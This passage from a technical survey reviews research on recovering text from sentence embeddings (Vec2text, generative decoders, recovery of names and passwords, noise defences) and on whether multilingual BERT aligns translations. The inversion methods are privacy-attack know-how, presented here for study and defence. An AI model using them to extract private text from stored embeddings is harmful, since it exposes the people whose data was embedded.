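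Song and Raghunathan's other two methods require only running BERT on sentences of one's choice. One trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each word in the vocabulary. The other trains a recurrent network that predicts one word at a time, based partly on the words it has already predicted.

Precision is the percentage of returned words that were in the sentence, and recall is the percentage of the sentence's words that the method returned. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The last column gives F1 when the training sentences came from Wikipedia.

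| Method | Uses BERT's weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, Wikipedia training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | Yes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | No training needed |
| Map back to word vectors | Yes | 50.28 | 49.17 | 49.72 | 45.05 |
| One classifier per word | No | 89.70 | 36.80 | 52.19 | 44.52 |
| One word at a time | No | 60.21 | 59.31 | 59.76 | 55.31 |

The recurrent network recovered about 60% of the words from BERT's embeddings, but direct search recovered almost nothing from the same vectors. Direct search alone would have suggested that the embeddings discard the words. Access to the weights can't reduce what is recoverable, since someone who has them could still train the recurrent network. The lower scores in the first two rows therefore reflect the methods, and 60% is a lower bound on what the vectors contain.

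Song and Raghunathan repeated both weight-based methods on embeddings from every second layer. Direct search did drastically worse on the higher layers, while the method with the learned map declined much less. Much of the information about words must therefore remain in the top layers, in a form that direct search can't recover.

These scores have two weaknesses. F1 gives "the" as much credit as a rare name, so a decoder can score well by returning common words. The sentences may also have been in BERT's pretraining data, as with Conneau and colleagues' tests.

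### Scoring a reconstruction

A method that recovers only a set of words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Some measures that take word order into account aren't much better. The table compares two possible reconstructions of "the dog bit the man", one with the roles reversed and one with the right meaning.

| Measure | "The man bit the dog" | "The man was bitten by the dog" |
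|---|---|---|
| F1 on the set of words | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| BLEU, sequences of one and two words | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Exact match | No | No |

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the original. It normally uses sequences of up to four words, but neither output here shares three words in a row with the original, so both would score 0. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three graded measures give a higher score to the sentence that reverses the event.

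This mistake can't happen with exact match, since a perfect copy has the same meaning, but even a missing comma counts as a complete failure.

*Vec2Sent* (Kerscher and Eger, 2020) measures word recovery and word order separately. It counts how often the output contains exactly the original words in any order, and how often it is identical to the original. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of outputs with the right words that also have them in the right order. If 30% of outputs had the right words and 24% were identical, the ratio would be 0.8.

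### Sample reconstructions from Vec2Sent

Kerscher and Eger trained a recurrent network to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding, one word at a time. At every step, the network received the embedding and the word it had just produced. They trained a separate network for each of nine encoders, using 1.4 million news sentences from 2007, and tested each one on 10,000 from 2008. No sentence had more than 15 tokens.

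The only BERT model among the nine was Sentence-BERT, fine-tuned on inference data, so these results don't describe pretrained BERT. Here is one example, with spacing and capitals tidied:

| Source of the vector | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | "The point is," Stoller adds, "I'm not sure." |
| LASER, a multilingual translation encoder | "The point is," Inger adds, "I'm not sure." |
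| InferSent | The point is, Bernstein adds, "I'm not sure." |
| Averaged word vectors | "I'm sure, it is the point," Stoller adds. |
| Sentence-BERT | "Well, I don't know, it's my question," Steinbre |

An average of fixed word vectors contains no word order, so the decoder must have supplied the order from what it had learned about news sentences. Its output from the averaged vectors is fluent and gets Stoller's name right, but it drops "not" and turns doubt into certainty. A reader who saw only this output might think the embedding recorded a whole sentence.

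Sentence-BERT's reconstruction keeps the doubt in the original sentence but little of its wording. Sentence-BERT ranked seventh of the nine encoders for exact copies, but first on 14 practical tasks such as judging sentiment. It ranked second on the ratio of exact copies to correct sets of words, so its decoder was comparatively good at ordering the words when it found them all. Kerscher and Eger suggest that contextual vectors may be harder to decode and that the inference training may have removed some of the wording. They didn't test pretrained BERT, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

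Across the encoders, that ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with results on the practical tasks, compared with 0.23 for the word content probe. Conneau and colleagues had found word content to be a good predictor, so its predictive value seems to depend on which encoders are compared, and nine is a small sample. The ranking of encoders stayed much the same when Kerscher and Eger used a simpler decoder or less training data, so the comparison between them is fairly trustworthy, but a stronger decoder could still raise all the scores.

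### Generating whole sentences

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, object that recovering the words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" leaves open who likes whom. Their generative inversion attack replaces the recurrent network with a language model that has GPT-2's design and starts from random weights. The sentence's embedding takes the place of the first token's vector, and the model learns to write the sentence after it by minimising

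$$-\sum_{i} \log p\big(w_i \mid f(x), w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding and $w_i$ is the next word. The five encoders they tested had all had training for sentence embeddings. The closest to pretrained BERT is a SimCSE model built on BERT.

The chat messages tested averaged about 12 words, and the Wikipedia-based sentences about 18. One message came from an environmental campaigner who loves plants and hiking. The decoder produced "I love plants and have a love for hiking" and a sentence about being an environmentalist from the message's Sentence-T5 embedding. Its output from the RoBERTa embedding mentioned nature and green spaces but not hiking.

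A fluent decoder could write plausible chat messages without any embedding, so Li, Xu and Song tested how many of the original words one would recover that way. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on the same kind of messages and gave it the first word of each test message. It recovered 13% of the message's words, or 23% if it also saw the preceding conversation. The attack recovered 72% with the SimCSE-BERT embedding, so most of the words it recovered depended on the embedding.

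The same comparison shows that similarity scores can overstate how much of a sentence has been recovered. Li, Xu and Song used another encoder to measure the cosine similarity between each output and the original. The outputs from SimCSE-BERT embeddings averaged 0.91, but those from the GPT-2 given only the first word still averaged 0.63.

*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments. Its F1 scores for the attack were mostly within a point or two of the originals, but the older word-set methods did much better than Li, Xu and Song had reported. The table gives both sets of results for SimCSE-BERT, in per cent. "Names" is the share of named people, places and organisations that each method recovered, and "one word at a time" is Song and Raghunathan's recurrent network.

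| Text and method | F1, original study | F1, repeat | Names, original study | Names, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, one word at a time | 39.50 | 55.14 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Chat, generated sentence | 63.11 | 63.22 | 55.57 | 51.00 |
| Wikipedia, one word at a time | 29.85 | 37.45 | 1.84 | 2.52 |
| Wikipedia, generated sentence | 36.76 | 36.42 | 16.53 | 15.15 |

In the repeat, the word-set method had the higher F1 on the Wikipedia sentences with all five encoders. But it recovered hardly any names, because it mostly returned words such as "the" and "to". Two methods can therefore have nearly the same F1 even when one method's output is far more informative about the sentence.

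This also makes the 60% figure for pretrained BERT less informative, since it came from the same kind of recurrent network. Song and Raghunathan don't break their score down by type of word, so common words may account for much of it. The network's failure to return names is weak evidence that the vectors lack them, because the generative decoder recovered about half of the names in chat messages from the same SimCSE-BERT embeddings.

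The generative decoder can hide missing details by replacing them with generic words. For a question about the population of Fresno, it recovered the topic and the type of question but left out the city's name in seven of ten attempts. Most of the outputs were questions about the population of "the city" in 2010.

### Guess, re-embed and correct

All these decoders write an answer and stop. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2text, which checks its answer against the embedding and tries again. The method assumes the attacker can run the encoder, which is realistic for embeddings from public models.

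One network makes a first guess, $x^{(0)}$, from the target embedding $e$. The program embeds the guess and compares the result with the target. A second network, the corrector, then writes a new version:

$$x^{(t+1)} = C\big(e,\ \phi(x^{(t)}),\ e-\phi(x^{(t)}),\ x^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. The difference $e-\phi(x^{(t)})$ gives the corrector the direction in which the guess misses the target. Morris and colleagues trained the corrector on pairs of first guesses and true texts, and it can apply the same kind of correction many times over.

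They illustrate this with a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

| Round | Cosine with target | Date of birth | Birthplace | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

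The second version had the wrong day and town, even though the cosine similarity had reached 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Morris and colleagues' main tests used GTR-base, an encoder for search built on the language model T5. Like bert-base, it gives each text 768 numbers. The decoder learned from 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, and these are its results on new passages:

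| Procedure | BLEU | Exact match, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6 |
| 50 corrections, several candidates at each round | 97.3 | 92.0 |

In the last row, the program keeps several versions of the text at each round, writes several corrections of each, and continues with the corrections whose embeddings are closest to the target. This raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0% with the same encoder and embeddings. So for about half of the passages, the embedding contained enough information to identify the text, but a less thorough search missed it.

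The decoder's general knowledge is unlikely to explain this result. A corrector that was not given the embedding of its latest guess recovered 4.2% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for one that was. The starting text made little difference. After 20 rounds, the program recovered 50.0% of passages when it began with random tokens and 51.6% when it began with a first guess from a trained model.

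Li, Xu and Song had argued that exact inversion is impossible because pooling can give different sentences the same vector. Morris and colleagues found no evidence of such collisions. Some pairs of sentences may still collide, but this evidently doesn't prevent recovery of most short passages.

Longer texts are harder to recover. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens were recovered exactly, compared with 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens. Word-level F1 for the longer passages was still 84%, so most inexact reconstructions contained many of the right words. The embedding's capacity can't be the obstacle, since 81 tokens need only about 1,200 bits and the embedding has 1,536 numbers.

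In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published GTR-base decoder and recovered 94.0% of passages exactly. They also tested leaked passwords, where knowledge of English is little help. A decoder for the OpenAI encoder recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones such as "huevos1998", and 4% of hard ones. The GTR-base decoder recovered none. GTR-base may not store such strings, but its decoder was also trained on less data, which could explain the result.

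### From 92% to 11% with the same encoder

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026) tested vec2text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, most of which were probably shorter than 32 tokens. On general chatbot instructions, they recovered 11.1% of the texts exactly from GTR-base embeddings, 18.5% from those of a Mistral encoder, and 24.5% from those of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They counted a match as exact even if the capitalization differed, which makes their test slightly easier to pass.

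GTR-base is the encoder from which Morris and colleagues had recovered 92%. Nearly everything else about the two tests was different.

| | Morris and colleagues | Elaasar and Lopes |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens | Instructions of 60 to 80 characters |
| Decoder's training texts | Wikipedia, up to 32 tokens | Web passages, up to 128 tokens |
| Passes through the training data | 100 | 2 |
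| Corrections | 50 | Up to 5 |
| Versions kept at each round | Several | 1 |
| Exact recovery from GTR-base | 92.0% | 11.1% |

Both figures depend on the test text and the length of the search as well as on GTR-base. Morris and colleagues tested the decoder on the kind of text it was trained on and gave it a long search. Elaasar and Lopes used unfamiliar text and a short search, and they say their result isn't a replication of the 92%. In the earlier study, 20 corrections without extra candidates gave 40.2% and one correction gave none, so the short search probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

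Training on longer texts may also have hurt. Seputis and colleagues found that decoders work best at the length they were trained on. On passages cut to 32 tokens, the 128-token decoder for OpenAI's older encoder recovered only 4.8% exactly, while Morris and colleagues reported 60.9% with a decoder trained for that length. But the 128-token decoder did very well on Quora questions, which average about 16 tokens, scoring 95.1 BLEU. So short texts aren't always a problem for it, and passages cut off mid-sentence may be harder than naturally short ones.

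The scores also varied a lot with the kind of text. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 9.8% of short pieces of computer code from the embeddings of OpenAI's encoder. Many health questions begin with a stock phrase like "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can learn to produce without information from the embedding. Unlike Li, Xu and Song, Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a test without embeddings, so their results can't show how much of the 47.4% came from the embeddings.

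Recovery also fell when a language model paraphrased the general instructions, from 24.5% for the original wording to 19.8% for the new wording with OpenAI's encoder, and from 11.1% to 8.1% with GTR-base. The paraphrases may have used less common phrasing, which the decoders tended to replace with more common phrasing, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't isolate the cause.

None of the encoders in either study is pretrained BERT.

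### A close embedding with the wrong words

Vec2text uses closeness to the target embedding as its guide, but a high cosine does not always mean that the text has been recovered. Wang, Cui and colleagues (August 2026) give a clear case in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. They tried to recover text from embeddings with added random noise, a common way of protecting stored vectors. One of the methods they compared, ZSInvert, searches in its main step for any string of tokens whose embedding is close to the target, without using a decoder trained on pairs of texts and embeddings. Their own method first learns to remove some of the noise and then runs vec2text.

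| Encoder | Method | BLEU, out of 1 | Word-level F1 | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | ZSInvert | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| GTR-base | Noise removal and vec2text | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| GTE-base | ZSInvert | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| GTE-base | Noise removal and vec2text | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

GTE-base is a search encoder with a design like BERT's. On its embeddings, the method that recovered hardly any of the words had the higher cosine, 0.96 against 0.86, so cosine is a misleading way to compare how much text the two methods recovered.

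Low word overlap doesn't prove that ZSInvert lost the meaning, since a good paraphrase can also score close to zero on BLEU. But Wang and colleagues describe its outputs as often hard to read, so it is unlikely that most of them were good paraphrases. The cosines of 0.86 and 0.96 would be easier to interpret if we knew the average cosine between unrelated texts in each encoder, which can also be high when an encoder's vectors are crowded together.

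Morris and colleagues found few outputs with a high cosine similarity but a low BLEU score. Their decoder had learned to write ordinary passages, so it rarely produced the odd strings that a free search can reach. Even when the embedding supplies the details, the decoder's knowledge of language helps reconstruction by ruling out texts that nobody would write.

### Wording that hardly affects distance

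Experiments on protecting embeddings also show that small changes to vectors can make the wording much harder to recover while barely affecting searches that rank texts by the distance between their vectors. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base vectors, search accuracy fell by only about 2%, but Vec2text's BLEU score dropped to 13% of its previous level. Seputis and colleagues got a similar result by rounding each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On a collection of arguments from debates, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while the search score stayed at 0.281.

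So this decoder recovered the exact wording from small differences between vectors that hardly change which texts are neighbours. An embedding can encode a comma, a date or the order of two nouns without placing sentences that share them closer together. This also follows from the argument about invertible maps.

Poor reconstruction from noisy or rounded embeddings does not show that the wording has been erased. On noisy GTR-base vectors, Wang and colleagues got a BLEU score of 0.19 from a vec2text decoder trained on noisy vectors and 0.49 after adding their noise-removal step, so the vectors still held much of the wording the decoder had first missed. Vec2text scored 0.63 on vectors without noise.

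The evidence that pretrained BERT's vectors preserve nearly the whole sentence is therefore indirect. Its mean-pooled vectors have as many numbers as GTR-base's, and probes show that they carry a good deal of information about word order. GTR-base's vectors preserve commas and dates, although training for search doesn't obviously require this. A vec2text decoder trained on mean-pooled BERT vectors would probably recover far more of the sentence than an unordered set of 60% of its words. Comparing the decoder's errors on "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would directly test whether the vectors preserve who bit whom.

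## Multilingual BERT: do translations get similar vectors?

In multilingual BERT (mBERT), a sentence's vector is usually closer to its translation's vector than to those of thousands of other sentences in the translation's language. But the vectors also encode which language a sentence is in, and cosine similarity between sentences in different languages is a poor measure of how similar their meanings are.

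### One model, 104 languages

mBERT has the same design as bert-base. Google trained it on the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias, according to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. All the languages share one vocabulary, which has 119,547 tokens by the count in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019). To stop English from dominating, the training program sampled each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to the power 0.7. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another therefore supplied about 126 times as many examples.

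Multilingual BERT was pretrained on the same two tasks as English BERT. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that nothing in the input marks the language, and nothing in the training rewards similar vectors for translations. A model can fill a gap in a German sentence using only what it has learned about German, so it could do well by handling each of the 104 languages separately. Pires and colleagues suggest that tokens common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, make vectors more similar across languages. Because these tokens have to work in every language, the words around them may get similar vectors too.

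### Moving English vectors onto German ones

To test whether translations match, Pires and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and ran each sentence through mBERT separately. At every layer they averaged its token vectors, leaving out [CLS] and the separator. They then calculated the average difference between the languages,

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i} (g_i - e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of an English sentence and $g_i$ that of its German translation. They added $\bar d$ to each English vector and checked whether the nearest German vector, by straight-line distance, belonged to the true translation. A random guess would be right once in 5,000 tries.

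For English and German, accuracy was above 50% in all but the lowest layers. The paper plots its results without giving exact figures, but the curves for English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu are similar, even though the languages in each pair use different scripts. Accuracy drops in the last few layers, possibly because mBERT needs language-specific information there to predict words.

The shift $\bar d$ contains no information about which sentence translates which. An average of differences equals the difference between the averages, so shuffling the German sentences would leave the shift unchanged. The matches must therefore come from mBERT's own vectors.

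An invented example with two numbers per vector shows what the shift does:

| Sentence | English vector | German vector |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is barking | (1, 0) | (4, 4) |
| The train is late | (−1, 0) | (2, 4) |

The English dog sentence is 5 away from its translation but only 4.1 away from the German train sentence, so the search wrongly returns the train sentence. The average difference between the languages is (3, 4), and adding it to the English vector moves it exactly onto its translation. If the languages had differed only in the second number, which carries no content here, the search would have worked without the shift.

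All the candidates in this search are German. If English sentences were included, the nearest vector to the English dog sentence would be the English train sentence, at a distance of 2. A model that ignored language would give translations the same vector, so the average difference would be zero. The shift is needed because the raw vectors encode the language as well as the content.

### Centring each language

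Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) tested this idea more fully in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*. They estimated each language's average vector from Wikipedia sentences and subtracted it from the vector of every sentence in that language. This centring requires no translations, but the language of each sentence must be known.

They then used cosine similarity to search for translations among 3,000 sentences. The results cover Czech, English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, although the paper's description of the data lists Hindi instead of Spanish. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the 30 combinations of source and target language.

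| Sentence vector | Raw | Centred | After a learned linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors, aligned across languages | 11.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| mBERT, [CLS] | 63.9 | 68.4 | 91.5 |
| mBERT, mean pooling | 77.6 | 83.8 | 98.3 |
| XLM-R, mean pooling | 88.3 | 92.3 | 99.6 |

The aligned word vectors did much worse than mBERT, even though they were aligned using bilingual dictionaries. XLM-R is a later model trained on far more text, also without translated pairs.

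For the last column, Libovický and colleagues used 500 to 3,000 translated pairs to learn a linear map from each language's vectors to English ones. The map worked on new sentences, so the vectors of different languages correspond in a regular way, though the raw distances between them don't fully reflect this.

The eighth layer performed best, with accuracy ranging from 78.3% for finding Czech translations of English sentences to 86.9% for finding French translations of Spanish ones.

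Retrieval is a fairly easy test of meaning, since a name or a date may be enough to pick one sentence out of 3,000. Libovický and colleagues acknowledge that spotting keywords could solve it. In a harder test, they compared English sentences with machine translations into German and checked whether the distance between the vectors predicted how much a person had to correct the translation. Although these distances can identify a sentence's translation, they barely predicted its quality. The correlation was 0.005 with centred vectors and 0.163 after the linear map.

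It is less clear how much information about a sentence's language remains after centring. A linear classifier identified the correct language, out of 73, for 96.0% of the mean-pooled vectors before centring and 85.3% after. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reported a much larger fall, from 91.9% to 28.5%.

In theory, a linear classifier trained in the usual way cannot use the vectors to identify the language once every language has exactly the same average. Centring did have this effect on the aligned word vectors, reducing accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, no better than guessing among their 44 languages. Some of the 85.3% accuracy may therefore come from imprecise estimates of the averages, so this result is weak evidence that mBERT encodes the language in some way other than a constant shift.

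### A language subspace for words

In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) looked for the language signal in the vectors of single tokens. They applied Elazar and colleagues' removal procedure to classifiers that identify 15 languages. They call the space formed by the removed directions a language-identity subspace.

They then clustered last-layer token vectors and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, on a scale from 0 to 100. The full vectors scored 80.5. The score rose to 90.4 when they kept only the language subspace and fell to 11.4 when they removed it.

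Removing the subspace also changed the language of mBERT's predictions. Before the removal, 76.7% of its top 50 predictions for tokens in English sentences were English words. This fell to 32.5% when Gonen and colleagues removed the subspace from both the token vectors and the vocabulary vectors that mBERT compares them with. The new predictions stayed close in meaning to the original word. For example, those for "mother" included the Dutch, Russian and Greek words for it. This is evidence that mBERT uses the subspace to determine the language of its predictions.

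A constant shift worked less well for translating words. Gonen and colleagues took an English word's vocabulary vector, subtracted the English average and added that of another language. The word nearest the result was the correct translation 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% without the shift. When they had mBERT complete a sentence stating what the word is in the other language, it was right 44.9% of the time. Simple vector arithmetic therefore does not recover much of what mBERT has learned about translating words.

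### The dispute over "BERT is not an interlingua"

An interlingua represents a sentence the same way in every language. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* that mBERT doesn't do this. They gave the uncased model about 15,000 inputs of two sentences each and compared the [CLS] vectors with those of their translations. The vectors for different languages were most similar in the lowest layers and became less similar in deeper ones. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) reported nearly the reverse, with similarity rising towards the middle layers and falling only moderately near the end.

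Neither result is about the distance between a sentence and its translation. Both studies used indices that compare the overall pattern of one language's vectors with that of another's:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the English vectors, and another in the French vectors, that rise and fall together across the sentence pairs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with those before, and averages the correlations.
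- PWCCA, which Singh and colleagues used, is a version of CCA that gives some of these correlations more weight, according to their importance in the original vectors.
- SVCCA first discards all but the main directions of variation, so tiny differences between vectors can't affect the result.
- CKA, which *First Align, then Predict* used, asks whether sentences with similar vectors in English also have similar vectors in French.

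The formula for CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two languages' vectors, one sentence per row, after subtracting each language's average. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Directions with a lot of variation count most.

Del and Fishel (2021) tried three indices and two pooling methods on cased mBERT in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*. They compared English with five other languages, using 10,000 translated pairs for each. This is how similarity changed from the lower layers to the middle ones:

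| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] vector | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Mean pooling | Rises slightly | Rises | Rises |

The languages diverge only with the combination that Singh and colleagues chose, which was comparing [CLS] vectors using PWCCA. The [CLS] token starts with the same vector in every input and changes little in the first few layers. Del and Fishel found that its cosine similarity in those layers was close to 1 for both translations and unrelated sentences. When they used it to search for translations among 10,000 candidates, accuracy in layers 0 to 4 was almost zero. The high early similarity that Singh and colleagues found therefore can't reflect shared meaning. PWCCA may have detected tiny differences between the vectors, such as traces of sentence length.

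In the later layers, mean pooling found the right translation about 30 percentage points more often than [CLS] did. This supports the view that mBERT's languages converge. The indices are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all subtract each language's average first and so ignore any constant difference between languages. In the example with the dog and the train, CKA would be a perfect 1 even though the raw search finds the wrong translation.

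CKA also ignores rotation, so two languages' vectors could point in different directions and still score 1. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) found that CKA was high even between models trained separately on one language each, and only slightly lower than for models trained on two languages together. Separately trained models have no shared space, because nothing makes a dimension in one correspond to the same dimension in the other. High CKA therefore shows that two languages' vectors are arranged similarly, not that they are in the same place.

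In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), Del and Fishel proposed a stricter index that compares vectors one dimension at a time. It is the absolute correlation between a dimension's values for English sentences and its values for their translations, averaged over all 768 dimensions. In mBERT the index rises to a peak of about 0.7, then falls slightly in the deepest layers. This is better evidence of a shared space than CKA, though like CKA the index ignores constant differences between languages.

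The same paper describes a case in which CKA failed. Del and Fishel trained a variant of XLM-R whose CKA was close to zero in its upper half. In those layers, a cosine search through 10,000 candidates still found the French translation of more than half of the English sentences.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity between languages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared four indices on 21 newer models by testing how closely each index tracked how well training on English tasks carried over to other languages. The rank correlation was 0.14 for CKA, 0.84 for Del and Fishel's index, and 0.90 for one based on whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. All 21 models generate text from left to right, and Holmström and colleagues make no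 claim about encoders such as mBERT.

Del and Fishel used mean pooling and CKA to compare all 378 pairs of 28 languages in mBERT and XLM-R. Most languages had similarly arranged sentence vectors in the middle layers, but Hindi and Urdu differed from the rest, and Swahili and Thai may have too.

### Similarity ratings across languages

Retrieval tests only whether the true translation ranks first. Semantic textual similarity (STS) pairs in two languages test whether sentences closer in meaning also have higher cosine similarity, and mBERT does badly on them. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) measured this with last-layer vectors in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*. The scores are Spearman correlations between cosine similarity and human ratings, multiplied by 100.

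| Languages of the two sentences | Raw | Corrected, each language separately | Corrected, using English directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and English | 60.82 | 71.99 | – |
| Spanish and Spanish | 64.15 | 70.88 | 65.69 |
| Arabic and Arabic | 51.76 | 64.26 | 52.76 |
| Spanish and English | 31.26 | 46.23 | 43.82 |
| Turkish and English | 17.78 | 25.59 | 19.89 |
| Arabic and English | 10.61 | 23.10 | 19.36 |

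Raw cosines correlate with human ratings about as strongly in Spanish as in English, but much less when one sentence is Spanish and the other English. For Arabic-English pairs, they hardly correlate at all. The eighth layer might have done better, since it was the best for retrieval.

The correction groups the vectors into clusters and removes the strongest directions from each to reduce anisotropy, which Rajaee and Pilehvar found in mBERT for all six languages they examined. The average cosine between random token vectors was between 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.34 for English BERT. No dimension accounts for more than about 4% of the average cosine in mBERT, whereas one dimension accounts for 38.5% in English BERT.

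For Spanish and English, directions found in English text alone gave 12.6 of the 15 points of improvement. For Turkish and English, they gave only 2.1 of 7.8. So the directions that distort cosines are partly the same across languages, and seem to overlap more for some language pairs than for others.

### Probing other languages

In *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders* (2019), Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues adapted nine of Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks to French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. They took sentences from Wikipedia and trained small neural networks on mBERT's [CLS] vectors and those of other encoders.

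English did not score clearly higher than the other languages. Averaged over the encoders, tense was fairly easy for the probes to detect in all the languages, and number (singular or plural) was easiest to detect in French and Spanish. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that this is because plural articles in those languages repeat the information. Scores were lowest for Russian and Turkish. The probes had less training data for Turkish, but that doesn't explain the low scores for Russian.

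Word content scores were close to zero for mBERT in every language. English BERT's [CLS] vector did far better on the original version of this task with a different probe, so the near-zero scores may reflect the small networks used as probes as much as mBERT itself. XLM, which was trained partly on translated sentences, scored lower than mBERT on nearly every task.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each language. High scores in both French and Finnish would show that a probe can detect tense in each language, but not that mBERT encodes it the same way in both. Training a probe on French and testing it on Finnish would test this more directly.

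### Script, language family and amount of text

mBERT can apply what it learns in one language to another written in a different script. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in one language and tested it in another. After training on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it correctly labelled 91.1% of words in Hindi, which uses Devanagari. After training on English, it scored 87.1% on Bulgarian but only 49.4% on Japanese. Word order may explain part of the gap, since English and Bulgarian usually put the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after. These results come from the token vectors of a fine-tuned model, so they are indirect evidence about sentence embeddings.

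mBERT does worse on words in an unfamiliar spelling. On text that mixes Hindi and English, its accuracy was 86.6% with the Hindi words in their usual script and 50.4% with the same words in Latin letters. Its pretraining data contained little Hindi in Latin letters, so what it learned about Hindi depends on the written form.

Related languages have more similar vectors. When Libovický and colleagues grouped languages by their average vectors, the groups matched known language families with a score of 82.4 out of 100, compared with 62.1 for random grouping. Singh and colleagues built a similar family tree. In the early layers, it closely follows how many word pieces the languages share. From layer 6 up, it groups Turkish, Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek together, even though Kazakh is written in Cyrillic. Word pieces may help connect languages, since *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*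 (2019) found that they worked much better across languages than whole words or single characters.

The evidence on whether the amount of training text matters is mixed. Gonen and colleagues gave mBERT an English word and its translation and had it predict the language of the translation. Its accuracy for each language had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the size of that language's Wikipedia. But in Del and Fishel's comparison, the main group includes Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, which they call low-resource, and excludes Hindi. Probing also recovered less information from mBERT and the other encoders for Russian than for Finnish, although Finnish generally has less text available.

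## Whether aligned vectors amount to a shared thought space

mBERT's vectors line up across languages well enough to pick out translations, but a thought space would have to do more. It would have to keep different thoughts apart and encode grammar the same way in every language, and the model would have to rely on the shared part. mBERT's raw distances do badly at separating thoughts, and there is little sign that it uses the same neurons for grammar in different languages. Encoders trained on translated sentences come closer, though they still confuse some sentences that differ only in a name or a number.

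### From interlingua to thought vectors

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine might translate by going down from one language to a base common to all languages, then up into another. Engineers later called this common form an interlingua. It appealed to them partly because it would require fewer systems. Direct translation among mBERT's 104 languages would take 10,712 systems, one for each direction between each pair. An interlingua would need only 208, one into it and one out of it for each language. But an interlingua was hard to design. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, so the interlingua would have to include that distinction even for translations from English into French.

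Neural networks seemed to make the design work unnecessary. Early neural translation systems turned each source sentence into a single vector. Geoffrey Hinton popularised the name "thought vectors" for these, and the Skip-Thought encoder's name reflects the same idea.

Matching translations can't establish that a vector deserves the name. An encoder that gave every sentence in every language the same vector would put all translations at a distance of zero and represent no thoughts at all. So for a sentence $s$, its translation $t$ and an altered translation $t'$ with a different meaning, we should also want

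$$\cos(f(s), f(t)) > \cos(f(s), f(t'))$$

where $f$ is the encoder. If $s$ is "The lawyer saved the author", $t$ might be its French translation and $t'$ the French for "The author saved the lawyer". Ordinary retrieval tests rarely include anything like $t'$. Their wrong answers are mostly about something else.

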